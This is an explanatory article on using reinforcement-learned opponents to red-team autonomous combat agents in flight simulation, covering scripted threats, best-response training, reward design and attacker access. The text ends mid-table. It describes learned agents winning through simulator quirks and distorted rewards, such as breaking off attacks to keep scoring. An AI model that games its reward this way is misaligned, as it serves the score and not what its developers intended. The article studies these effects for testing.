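# Learned opponents as automated red teams in combat simulation

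## What is a learned opponent in a combat simulation?

A learned opponent is an enemy agent in a combat simulation whose behavior comes from reinforcement learning, a method by which software improves through trial and error. Testers use learned opponents to look for weaknesses in autonomous combat systems, such as software that flies a fighter or steers an interceptor drone. In military exercises, the friendly side is called blue and the enemy side red. Learned opponents automate part of the work of a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find out where blue fails.

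Suppose a company has built software that flies a fighter aircraft. This software, the system under test, flies a blue aircraft in a simulator against a red aircraft whose software is trained only to beat this particular blue agent. The testers freeze blue, so that it doesn't change, and let red fight it many thousands of times. After each batch, the training program adjusts red toward whatever won more often. If red ends up winning most of the fights, the testers replay them and look for the situation in which blue goes wrong.

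Blue systems of this kind have already flown real aircraft. In July, Smith (2026) reported in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that an AI agent had controlled a modified F-16 from the operational fleet, with a test pilot in the cockpit who could take over at the flip of a switch. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the Swedish manufacturer Saab trained an agent in simulation and then flew it on its Gripen E fighter.

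### The simulated engagement

A combat simulator keeps a list of numbers, called the state, that describes both aircraft, and updates it at short fixed intervals called time steps. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of one such simulator, used in an AI pilot competition run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulator models a dogfight, or combat within visual range, in which the aircraft have only guns.

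Each agent receives an observation fifty times per simulated second and returns settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. A flight dynamics model then computes how the two F-16s move. The observation includes the agent's own position, velocity, attitude, remaining health and fuel, and all of these except fuel for the other aircraft. The simulator adds no sensor noise, so the observation always gives the enemy's exact position.

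No bullets fly. An aircraft takes damage whenever it sits inside a narrow cone (2 degrees of aperture) that extends from the other aircraft's nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

The rate is 1 at 500 feet, one half at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft loses when its health reaches zero or when it descends below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck". If neither aircraft has lost after 300 seconds, the fight is a draw. Each side therefore makes 15,000 decisions in a full-length engagement.

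Other simulators set these rules differently, which changes which tactics win. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same open-source flight model, JSBSim, but its gun reaches 3.5 kilometers across an angle of 8 degrees, and a target inside that zone has an 80 percent chance of destruction at every step, which lasts a hundredth of a second. Two steps in the zone destroy the target with a probability of 96 percent, so training rewards a momentary crossing. Under the rules that Pope and colleagues describe, an attacker has to keep its nose on the target while the damage adds up, so training rewards steady pursuit.

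Sensor models vary just as much. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) found many environments where agents see the complete state, and fewer that restrict them to a radar cone or add noise that grows with distance. The choice matters most in combat beyond visual range, where detection, lock-on and missile guidance depend on radar.

### How the opponent learns

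In reinforcement learning an agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The function that turns observations into actions is its policy, usually a neural network. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as an average over everything random in the fight:

J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T]

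Here π is the policy, Rₜ is the reward at step *t*, T is the last step and E is the average. Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

Developers don't have to tell red which maneuvers to fly, but they do have to choose its reward, which is difficult. An untrained agent that flies at random almost never points its nose at the enemy at close range, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Developers often respond with reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate achievements, such as a better angle on the target. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that shaping tends to encourage behavior the developers never intended, and that it narrows the search because people have written part of the solution in advance. As a result, a red agent can collect shaped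 rewards for good positions without exposing a fault in blue, and it can miss a fault that lies outside its designers' idea of good flying.

### Zero-sum games, best responses and self-play

A duel is a two-player zero-sum game if whatever one side gains, the other side loses. Write U(b, r) for blue's expected return when blue flies policy b and red flies policy r. Then:

red's expected return = −U(b, r)

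Scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 makes the game zero-sum. Scoring by damage dealt does not, because two aircraft that meet head-on can both deal damage. The simulator that Pope and colleagues describe rewards damage dealt, so an agent that maximizes this reward is pursuing a slightly different goal from winning the match.

The best response to a fixed blue policy is the red policy that does as well as possible against it:

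BR(b) = the r that makes U(b, r) smallest

Freezing blue makes this search manageable. Murphy explains that each player in a game can treat the others as part of its environment, but that this environment keeps changing if the others are also learning. Against a frozen blue agent, red faces a stable problem, so ordinary single-agent algorithms apply. However, these algorithms only approximate a best response. Red may settle on a mediocre tactic and never find a much better one, so a failed search is weak evidence that blue is sound. Blue's exploitability is how much a true best response would gain beyond the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

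Self-play trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. In the simplest version one policy π flies both aircraft, and from the learner's seat the next state s′ follows from the present state s and its own action a with probability

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(a′ | ψ(s)) · p(s′ | s, a, a′)

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible actions a′, and ψ swaps the two sides so that the policy sees the fight from the other cockpit. The opponent improves whenever the learner does, and the developers need no human games to learn from. Murphy notes that self-play provably settles into an equilibrium in zero-sum games where the players see everything. With hidden information it can go round in circles and leave policies that are easy to exploit.

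A common remedy is to keep old copies of the agent. At the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), DeMay and colleagues stored past agents in a repository and trained the newest one against them. They added a copy of the newest agent to the repository once it reached a set win ratio. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to a contest with unequal sides, in which pursuing drones and an evader each build up a pool of frozen policies. Half of the training episodes use the latest opponent, and the rest draw from the pool with weights of (1 − x)², where x measures how well the learner already does against that opponent. An opponent beaten nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.01, and one beaten twice in ten gets 0.64, so the learner practices more often against the opponents it finds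 hard to beat.

Self-play produces an agent with general skill against opponents like itself, while best-response training produces an agent that specializes in fighting one system and may fly badly against others.

### Training partner, benchmark, search for failures

Developers put learned opponents to three uses, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

An opponent used as a training partner is there to improve blue, as in the drone pools described above. It helps to vary the opponents. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in a similar contest that agents trained only against the latest opponent tended to forget how to handle earlier ones, and some performed poorly or even crashed when the opponent hovered or flew erratically.

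As a benchmark, the opponent stays fixed while different blue systems take turns against it, so their developers can compare results. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, APL gave its red agents to the eight competing teams for practice, then scored the teams against APL agents in the early rounds. APL kept updating the agents, but a good score in such an arrangement may still partly reflect familiarity with them.

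In a search for failures, red learns while blue stays fixed. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting video games, freezes an agent on one side, trains an "exploiter" on the other until it stops improving, and records how often the exploiter wins. The exploiter won 94 percent of the time even against agents from league training, an elaborate form of self-play with a population of opponents. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained attackers against existing agents in simulated robot contests, including one between two humanoids in a round arena. Its title has become the name for policies that defeat a particular frozen agent through ordinary actions in the shared environment, without tampering with the agent's inputs. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) applies a learned opponent to security, where an intruder watches a team of patrol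 robots for a limited time and then has to choose its attack.

Only the search for failures is red-teaming in the full sense, but much of the public evidence on air combat comes from opponents used as training partners and benchmarks. If blue loses to an opponent that wasn't built to find its weaknesses, testers have found one with little effort, but if blue wins, they have learned little about what a purpose-built opponent would do.

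### Why developers want them

Air forces cannot borrow an enemy's aircraft to test against. Those aircraft are also hard to describe in open research because the performance of military radars and sensors is typically secret, as Pierron and Lahire point out. Air forces instead hire private companies to fly the enemy's part, known as "red air". Everstine reported in *USAF's Combat Boss Pushes For More Private Red Air* that the head of the US Air Combat Command wanted more private red air, although the hired aircraft cannot replicate the most advanced threats.

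Human red pilots are also scarce. The US Air Force was nearly 1,850 pilots short of its goal in 2024, and 1,142 of the empty posts were for fighter pilots, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force needs more fighter pilots for more airpower, report says*. The service's vice chief of staff told Congress of an "acute shortage" of fighter pilots in a written statement (Lamontagne, *VCSAF Lamontagne Statement*). Simulated enemies in current pilot training also need people, because they act so predictably that instructors have to control many aspects of them by hand, according to Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*.

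A human pilot would also need about 83 hours in the cockpit to fly a thousand engagements of 300 seconds, while a simulator can run faster than real time. A learned opponent saves time only after it has been trained, though, and training can be long. Pierron and Lahire cite the Lockheed Martin agent built by Pope and colleagues, whose basic maneuvering policies took nearly a month to train on a large cloud server. Once trained, such an agent can fly as many fights as the testers want, from starting positions they choose.

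### What a red victory leaves open

When red wins, testers still have to decide whether it has found a real weakness. A drone that crashes because its target hovers clearly has a defect. A blue fighter that loses only to one unusual sequence of turns from one starting position is harder to judge, because it might never face that situation in service.

Red may also win by exploiting flaws in the simulator rather than weaknesses in blue. Its training rewards whatever wins under the programmed rules, even if it depends on their oddities. Under the hard-deck rule, for instance, red can win without firing by drawing blue below 1,000 feet. That tactic is a simulator artifact unless the hard deck represents something real, such as the ground. Careful modeling reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* took its flight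 dynamics from real flight data, but its policies remained sensitive to errors in mass, inertia and motor limits. The difference between behavior in simulation and on hardware is called the sim-to-real gap.

Finally, red may not resemble a real enemy. Real adversaries want to survive, follow orders and work from partial information, and they do not get to rehearse thousands of times against a frozen copy of the system they will fight. The patrol study limits its intruder's observation time for this reason, but still says the method is no substitute for true red-teaming, in which attackers could plan at length and also target the people, computer networks and physical security around the robots.

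## What do scripted threats test, and what do they leave out?

Most enemies in military simulations have been scripted threats, which follow rules that people write in advance. *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (van Oijen and Toubman, 2021) described this as industry practice for computer-generated forces, the software-controlled aircraft, ships and soldiers that populate a simulation. Flying blue against a scripted threat shows whether blue can handle the behavior in the script, but gives little information about how blue would do against an enemy that behaves differently.

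### How doctrine becomes rules

Developers usually build a script in three steps, according to Gorton and colleagues. They interview experts about how the enemy fights, turn the answers into a conceptual model, and then program that model as rules. For example, if enemy doctrine is to break off an attack when a missile warning sounds, the rule's condition is that the warning is on, and its action is to turn away and descend. Developers take the numbers, such as the range of the enemy's radar, from intelligence estimates.

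Knowledge can get lost at each step. A pilot might explain that an enemy will try to make you overshoot if you come in too fast, but the programmer needs to know how fast, how close, and how long the enemy keeps trying. If nobody supplies those numbers, the programmer guesses, and the guess becomes part of the threat. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, write that instructors often depend on software engineers to build these models. Getting the behavior right can take several rounds, so training material may lag behind changes in the aircraft or the operational environment.

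The rules come in several formats. A finite-state machine divides behavior into states, such as patrol, attack and evade. Only one state is active at a time, and each has conditions for switching to another. In *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis on air combat behavior, Toubman (2020) points out that developers can draw a state machine as a diagram and see every possible switch, while the interactions in a long list of rules become hard to follow.

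State machines were long the dominant technique, but Evensen, Stien and Bentsen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment describe behavior trees as increasingly popular. Behavior trees spread through computer games, starting with *Halo 2* in 2004, the first high-profile game to use them. The simulator runs the tree from the top at every tick. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. A fallback node for defense could first try to force an overshoot, then try a hard turn, then a dive. Because every node returns success, failure or "running", developers can insert a new branch without rewriting the others.

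Behavior that people write by hand can be complex. TacAir-Soar, an automated pilot from the 1990s, flew many types of aircraft using production rules, which are if-then statements that a program checks continually against the current situation. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it could carry out complex goals and plans, coordinate with humans and accept new orders in flight. During a 1997 exercise that ran for 48 continuous hours, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft.

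Developers usually write these rules inside a simulation framework that already models the aircraft, sensors and weapons. One example is the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM). Its main users are the Defense Department's acquisition, operations analysis and research communities, according to DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information center. AFSIM's scripting language offers several ways to model an agent. Kamrud (2015) warns in *Unified Behavior Framework for Discrete Event Simulation Systems* that developers generally choose a single technique, which restricts what the agent can do and can require a lot of testing in edge cases.

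VR-Forces, a commercial package, takes commands at a higher level than stick and throttle. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) compares these commands to its own, which set a desired height, speed and course. A script using such commands specifies where the aircraft should go, and an autopilot flies it there.

An aircraft scripted in any of these formats has no instructions for a situation its developers didn't think of. Choate argues in *Extending AFSIM with Behavioral Emergence* that unless complex behavior can emerge from simpler parts, the designer of an AFSIM agent has to write methods for every combination of circumstances the agent may meet. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations.

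### Validation and accreditation

Before an armed force relies on a threat model, it needs reasons to trust it. The US Department of Defense divides this assessment into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified. Validation checks how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose, so a model accredited for pilot training needs separate accreditation before anyone uses it to evaluate a new weapon.

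A threat's physical performance is easier to validate than its behavior. Analysts can compare a simulated missile's range with intelligence estimates or flight data. They rarely have a comparable record of how a foreign pilot reacts to a pursuer at a given distance, so they must rely on doctrine and expert judgment. Toubman accepts that nobody can completely validate a behavior model and that partial validation must suffice.

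A reviewer can go through a script rule by rule and ask what evidence supports each one, but can't do this with a neural network because it has no list of rules. Testers also want a learned opponent partly for tactics that doctrine doesn't contain, so if reviewers accept only behavior that matches doctrine, they will reject some of what the testers were looking for.

### A worked example: forcing an overshoot

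Suppose developers want a red fighter to slow sharply when a pursuer closes from behind, so that the pursuer flies past and ends up in front of red's gun. They might script this as a state machine with three states.

| State | What red does | When red leaves the state |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Turns toward blue | Blue is within 30 degrees of red's tail, no more than 2,000 feet away and closing at more than 40 knots: go to Brake |
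| Brake | Cuts the throttle, opens the air brakes, slows to 250 knots and weaves to spoil blue's aim | Blue passes in front: go to Attack. 15 seconds pass: go to Turn |
| Turn | Turns hard toward blue's side | Blue is no longer behind: go to Attack |

Suppose blue now arrives 2,000 feet behind red at 400 knots while red flies at 350. Blue is closing at 50 knots, so red brakes. If red loses 10 knots every second and blue holds its speed, red reaches 250 knots after 10 seconds. By then the closing speed has risen to 150 knots, and blue has gained about 1,690 feet. Blue covers the last 310 feet in a little over a second and flies past.

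This is a reasonable test of whether blue controls its closing speed. A sound blue agent would also slow down, or pull up to trade speed for height, and stay behind red. If it repeatedly flies past red, the testers have found a defect and know what caused it.

However, the rule covers only a small set of situations. It is never triggered if blue closes at 30 knots. The gun in the AlphaDogfight simulator does damage out to 3,000 feet, so blue could also follow red from 2,500 feet and shoot without triggering the rule. The script has no special response to a second blue aircraft. If the fight starts head-on, red turns toward blue regardless of either aircraft's speed or height.

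### Overfitting to the script

Testing a finished blue agent against this script is harmless if the testers remember how little it covers. Training blue only against the script is riskier, because blue can learn to win by triggering the rule.

Blue might close at 45 knots, cross the 2,000-foot line, and immediately throttle back and climb. The script then locks red in the Brake state for up to 15 seconds. Available lift grows with the square of speed, so at 250 knots red's wings can produce only about half the lift they could at 350, and red can no longer turn hard. Blue drops back in behind red and shoots. This works nearly every time, so training reinforces it.

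The same maneuver is a mistake against a red aircraft that turns hard as soon as it sees a pursuer. Blue climbs and slows down needlessly, which gives red time to bring its nose around. Blue also has no practice at what follows, because its training fights never reached that point. It has overfitted to the script, learning the peculiarities of one opponent instead of how to fight.

The notation from the previous section shows why a high score doesn't reveal the problem. If *s* is the script, training looks for the blue policy *b* that makes U(*b*, *s*) as large as possible, and results against other red policies play no part in the search. Since the script is itself one of the policies that red could fly,

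min over *r* of U(*b*, *r*) ≤ U(*b*, *s*)

Blue's worst possible result is therefore never better than its result against the script, and it could be far worse.

Strand and colleagues note that when simulated enemies are predictable, human pilots may also exploit the enemies' weaknesses instead of concentrating on the training objectives. Developers can make scripts harder to exploit by varying the thresholds and starting positions, or by training blue against a collection of scripts. These changes would defeat the trick described here, but blue would still meet only the variations the developers thought to include.

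### Where scripts are the better tool

Scripts are useful in testing because, when blue loses, a tester can look up which rule red was following and check whether doctrine supports it. Neural networks lack this transparency. Källström and Heintz consider that a problem in military training, where an instructor may have to explain a simulated enemy's actions in the debriefing.

Scripts also make tests easy to repeat. From the same starting position and with the same random numbers, red reacts to the same blue actions in the same way, so developers can rerun a fight after a software update and attribute any change to blue. A frozen learned opponent is also repeatable, but a tester can't read its policy beforehand to see which situations it will test. In training, however, predictability is a drawback. Toubman told Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, that a script always makes the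 aircraft move in the same way, and training against it soon becomes boring and ineffective.

Running a script takes almost no computation, since the computer only checks a few conditions at each step. The work is in writing and testing the script, which Toubman described in the same interview as quite a development effort. A learned opponent replaces much of that work with computing time and reward design.

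The strongest reason to keep scripts is that they can be based on evidence about a real force. If blue loses to a known enemy tactic, nobody has to argue about whether the situation is realistic. Van Oijen and Toubman advocate machine learning but advise against it where an instructor needs precise control over an enemy or simulated forces have to follow procedures "according to the book". It makes sense to run the scripts first, since a blue agent that fails against known tactics needs fixing before anyone spends weeks training an opponent to search for unknown ones.

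### Adding learning to computer-generated forces

Several European groups have tried to combine existing simulation tools with machine learning, but the tools have been an obstacle. Van Oijen and Toubman, of the Dutch aerospace center NLR, checked the websites of nine simulation packages, including VR-Forces, and found no mention of machine learning on any. Some packages they had worked with either could not run faster than real time or became inaccurate when they did. NLR therefore adapted its own lightweight air combat simulator for training and built connections so the resulting behavior could run in other packages.

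Källström and Heintz, of Saab and Linköping University, connected software for computer-generated forces to a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. Their paper describes the design and the difficulties rather than combat results. Agents see only part of the situation, have to cooperate with allies, and may receive a reward only at the end of a long mission.

For that last difficulty, Källström and Heintz recommend a form of reward shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives every state *s* a potential φ(*s*) and adds this reward when the agent moves to a new state *s′*:

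F = γφ(*s′*) − φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor. Even this version has odd effects far from the goal. If the potential is minus the distance to a target in kilometers and γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from 100 to 100.5 kilometers away gets a reward of −99.495 + 100, or about +0.5, for flying in the wrong direction. Flying half a kilometer closer gives about +1.5, which is still the larger reward, but the agent has to learn from the difference between two positive rewards.

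In the Norwegian LEAD system, even a simple task took 1,290 hours of simulated flight to learn. Strand and colleagues trained a simulated wingman to hold a position relative to a lead aircraft that flew straight at constant height. At each step, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, which rose as the agent got closer to its assigned position. The training ran in 4 hours and 18 minutes on one computer, about 300 times faster than real time. In testing, the agent came within 250 meters of its position in 7,597 of 9,000 runs, or 84 percent.

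In about half of the training runs, the agents seemed to learn nothing, even with settings that had worked before. The flight model also ignored gravity and air pressure to save time. The experiment had no weapons or enemy, so it shows that the software works but provides no evidence about learned opponents in combat.

### Dynamic scripting and a comparison with hand-written enemies

Dynamic scripting is a compromise between hand-written rules and neural networks. People write a collection of rules, each with a weight, and the program assembles scripts from it, favoring rules with higher weights. After each fight, it raises the weights of rules that contributed to a win and lowers the weights of rules that contributed to a loss. The scripts remain readable, but the program can't produce a maneuver that isn't in the collection.

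Toubman used this method to train teams of simulated fighters. In one experiment, a team whose members coordinated by communicating was 20 percent more effective than one without explicit coordination. The thesis also compared a simple reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with one designed to be less sparse and more stable. Toubman reports that the new reward improved final performance by 12.6 percent.

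The thesis also tested both machine-generated and hand-written enemies against human fighter pilots. Professionals had already written four state machines, each for a group of four red aircraft. Toubman broke these into rules and added variants, such as a turn of −90 degrees where the original turned 90. The red team then trained for 40 fights against a scripted blue team in one starting formation, and for another 40 against the same team in a different one.

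In an early version of the method, a red aircraft that was attacking one opponent while under attack from another could switch back and forth between the two, because small movements triggered its offensive and defensive rules in turn. Toubman remarks that this behavior might be quite effective in automated simulations, but it looked too unlike a human pilot's to be acceptable for training, so the final version generated state machines instead.

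Sixteen active Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot then flew against both kinds of enemy in teams of four, without knowing which was which. Five weapons instructors watched recordings of the fights and rated red's behavior on nine items. The ratings were statistically equivalent on six items. The machine-generated enemies scored higher on two others, for coming within a threatening range more often (3.92 against 3.18 on a five-point scale) and for reacting more often to the zone blue's weapons could reach (3.33 against 2.75). Toubman interprets these higher scores as more challenging behavior. The ninth item was inconclusive.

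Toubman concludes that the generated enemies are valid for training "to a moderate extent", which seems fair. Ratings could differ by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points and still count as equivalent, a wide margin on a five-point scale, and the agreement between instructors was only moderate. The program also built its enemies from the professionals' own rules, so some similarity was to be expected. One instructor found several of the generated maneuvers interesting for training but unrealistic, since they brought no obvious tactical advantage.

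The experiment compares how the enemies behaved. It does not measure how often the pilots lost or which mistakes each kind of enemy exposed, which matter most for red-teaming. The generated enemies had also trained against a scripted blue team rather than the pilots they later met, so their training did not search for those pilots' weaknesses.

A direct test would freeze one autonomous blue agent, fly it against scripted and learned opponents from the same starting positions, and record blue's failures against each. The learned opponent would need enough training against that particular blue agent. Van Oijen and Toubman propose a similar use for NLR's engagement training, in which red would learn to look for weaknesses in existing blue tactics, but report no scores.

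## How is an opponent trained to defeat a particular system?

To train an opponent against a particular system, testers freeze that system and build it into the simulator, so the opponent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. They then choose what the opponent observes, controls and is rewarded for, run a standard learning algorithm, and stop by a rule they set in advance.

### Freezing blue

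A combat simulator needs an action from each side before it can compute what happens next. Write P(s′ | s, a, a′) for the probability that it moves from state *s* to state *s′* when red takes action *a* and blue takes action *a′*. Blue's frozen policy *b* chooses each action with a fixed probability b(a′ | s). Averaging over blue's actions removes blue from the problem:

P_b(s′ | s, a) = Σ b(a′ | s) · P(s′ | s, a, a′)

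Suppose red is close behind blue, and blue turns left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent. If red turns left, it stays on blue's tail with probability 0.9 when blue also turns left and 0.1 when blue turns right. Red's overall chance of staying behind is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Blue's habit of turning left is now part of red's environment, like a prevailing wind. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) defines the transition probabilities in the same way, by averaging over the opponent's actions.

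Red's objective is to find the policy *r* that maximizes

J_b(r) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is red's reward at step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and the average runs over fights in which red flies *r* and the states follow P_b. If red's reward is always the negative of blue's, the policy that maximizes this sum is the best response to *b*.

*Adversarial Policies* uses this reduction and argues that a frozen opponent is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. The paper also explains that red has to learn P_b by playing, because P_b depends on blue's policy and is unknown even to testers who know the simulator's rules exactly.

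The formula assumes that blue reacts only to the current state. Many agents have memory, including the victims in three of the four robot contests in *Adversarial Policies*. If blue has memory, it can react differently to two positions that look identical to red, depending on what happened earlier in the fight. Red can partly compensate if its own network has memory too. The reduction fails altogether if blue keeps learning during the fights.

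The same substitution works for teams. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* freezes the other side during each episode, so the pursuing drones only have to solve the problem of cooperating with each other. The substitution also works when the two sides take turns learning. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) holds a destabilizing adversary fixed while the flight controller learns, then reverses the roles.

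### What red sees and controls

The choice of observations affects how well red learns and how realistic it is. Greco's master's thesis on simulated dogfighting, *ACE*, gave each agent 20 numbers about its own aircraft, such as position, attitude, speed and angle of attack. A fuller version added the same numbers for the other aircraft, along with the angles and distance between the two. With these observations and long training, the stronger agent landed an average of 15.0 shots in ten evaluation fights. In a version that kept the angles but removed the opponent's state, the figure fell to 8.3. The results varied widely between fights, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction makes sense because red aims better when it has blue's exact state.

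Real aircraft rarely have such information. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Search, a US Air Force test pilot, describes how the AI agent aboard the VISTA, an F-16 modified for research flights, received the adversary's data directly instead of detecting the adversary with sensors. Fewer than 100 parameters may be enough to describe the adversary's state, while real sensors can produce megabits of data per second.

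Testers also decide how directly the red agent controls its aircraft. *Search* considers an agent unlikely to succeed by moving an F-16's control surfaces itself, because the airframe is unstable without its flight control computer. Agents can instead operate the stick, rudder and throttle, or give higher-level commands to an autopilot. Higher-level commands shorten the search, but red can then find only weaknesses that the autopilot's maneuvers can expose.

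### Two common algorithms

Most of the work on air combat uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects a batch of fights with red's current policy and estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. It then makes the better actions more likely, but only a little at a time. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

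min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 10 percent, the algorithm gains nothing by raising it above 12 percent in one update. This keeps a lucky batch from wrecking the policy. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps its old experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it usually needs less simulated flying. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the return from each action. SAC also adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the actor's choices are. The bonus helps in a search for unknown weaknesses because red keeps trying different maneuvers instead of settling early on one that works fairly well. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a Lockheed Martin agent trained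 with SAC, using a memory of 5 million steps, or about 28 hours of flight.

Red and blue can be trained with different algorithms. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car with PPO and its adversary with TD3, which, like SAC, reuses old experience.

### When to stop

*Adversarial Policies* trained each attacker for 20 million steps because further training had brought little improvement. This was less than 3 percent of the victim's own training and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The paper trained five attackers against each victim, each from a different random starting point, and kept the best. Repeating the training matters because a single run may fail only because of an unlucky start.

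Another rule is to stop training at a threshold, such as the win ratio that APL's agents needed to join its repository. That suits a training partner, but a search for failures can then end at the first weakness and miss a worse one. A fixed budget also makes successive versions of blue easier to compare. If red never wins, testers can report that it failed in five attempts of 20 million steps each, which is more informative than saying that blue is robust.

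Testers need to check that training worked before they use red's results. The driving study confirmed that the car's reward fell when it met the trained adversary. *Adversarial Policies* also ran opponents that moved at random or did nothing, to test whether unusual behavior alone could beat the victim.

### How much of blue red can see into

So far red has had only black-box access, which means it can play against blue but cannot see how blue decides. With gray-box access it can also query blue's outputs, and with white-box access it can read the activations inside blue's network.

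In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured what an attacker saves by having extra access to its target. They trained 20 agents to play a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven, then trained attackers against each of them for 50 million steps. One type was black-box. A second saw the probabilities of the target's next actions and the target's estimate of how well the match was going. A third saw activations from the last layer of the target's network, and a fourth saw both those activations and the outputs available to the second.

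The action probabilities showed the attacker what the target was likely to do next. The target's estimate of its own prospects was useful because the two sides had opposing goals, so the attacker could reverse the sign to get a rough initial estimate of its own prospects. All three types of attacker became stronger than the black-box attackers. Those that read the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million.

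Casper and colleagues argue that this gives defenders an advantage, because usually only a network's developers can read it. It is unknown whether the tenfold saving carries over to air combat. The method also poses a problem for red-teaming, because the attackers read the target's network throughout the match, not only during training. A red fighter that knows blue's next move may win in ways no real enemy could, so testers would have to check that a red agent with ordinary sensors can reproduce the failure.

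If blue comes from a contractor who won't share the network, testers can train a substitute on recordings of its play. Bui and colleagues trained an "imitator" to copy the victim's behavior in recorded contests, and fed its predictions to the attacker. In four simulated robot games, the attacker won or tied more often than attackers trained with earlier methods that relied on play alone. An imitator only approximates blue, and it has the least data on situations that blue has rarely met.

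### A gun fight with one reward at the end

Under the AlphaDogfight rules, each aircraft acts 50 times a second for up to five minutes, or up to 15,000 times per fight. Suppose red is rewarded only at the end of a fight, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This is called a sparse reward. If red trains for 20 million steps and every fight runs the full five minutes, it gets only 1,333 results from which to learn which of its 20 million actions mattered.

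Discounting can make this nearly impossible. Pope and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which is common. Suppose red makes a clever turn and destroys blue 12 seconds, or 600 steps, later. At the moment of the turn, the win is worth 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024, of its full value. For a win 15,000 steps away, at the end of a full-length fight, the fraction is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶. A discount factor of 0.99995 raises it to almost half, but still doesn't identify which of red's decisions led to the win.

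A shaped reward gives red earlier feedback. If red also earns up to 0.001 per step for pointing its nose at blue, the clever turn is rewarded within a second or two. With the higher discount factor, however, red can earn more by following blue than by winning. When red is behind blue after 72 seconds, shooting earns it 1 and ends the fight, while holding its fire and following blue for the remaining 11,400 steps earns it about 8.7 after discounting.

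Something similar may have happened to the Lockheed Martin agent. During training, Pope and colleagues multiplied the aircraft's health by ten and gave no reward for finishing off the opponent. They suspect this taught the agent to value its future position over immediate damage and to "give away near victories". In the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, it broke off its attacks inside 800 feet to set up the next pass, while the opposing agent kept shooting.

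*Adversarial Policies* used only a sparse reward, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie, which avoided the biases of reward shaping. In air combat, developers have mostly found that they need the extra rewards that shaping adds.

Greco compared two shaped rewards. The zero-sum reward scored each agent by its advantage over the other. The individual reward scored each agent separately, with rewards for good positions, hits and kills, and penalties for damage and wasted time. After short training, the agents with the zero-sum reward landed no shots in ten evaluation fights, while the two with individual rewards averaged 6.7 and 2.5 hits. Greco concludes that individual rewards produce more effective fighters. But the firing zone also differed, at 900 meters and 15 degrees for the zero-sum reward and 1,500 meters and 30 degrees for the individual one, so the comparison doesn't show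 which difference mattered.

### How the reward selects the failure

The reward also decides which of blue's weaknesses red will find. Suppose three tactics against the same frozen blue agent would have these results:

| Red's tactic | Blue shot down | Blue crashes | Red lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on gun attack | 70% | 0% | 65% |
| Descending turns near the hard deck | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Flying away at full speed | 0% | 0% | 2% |

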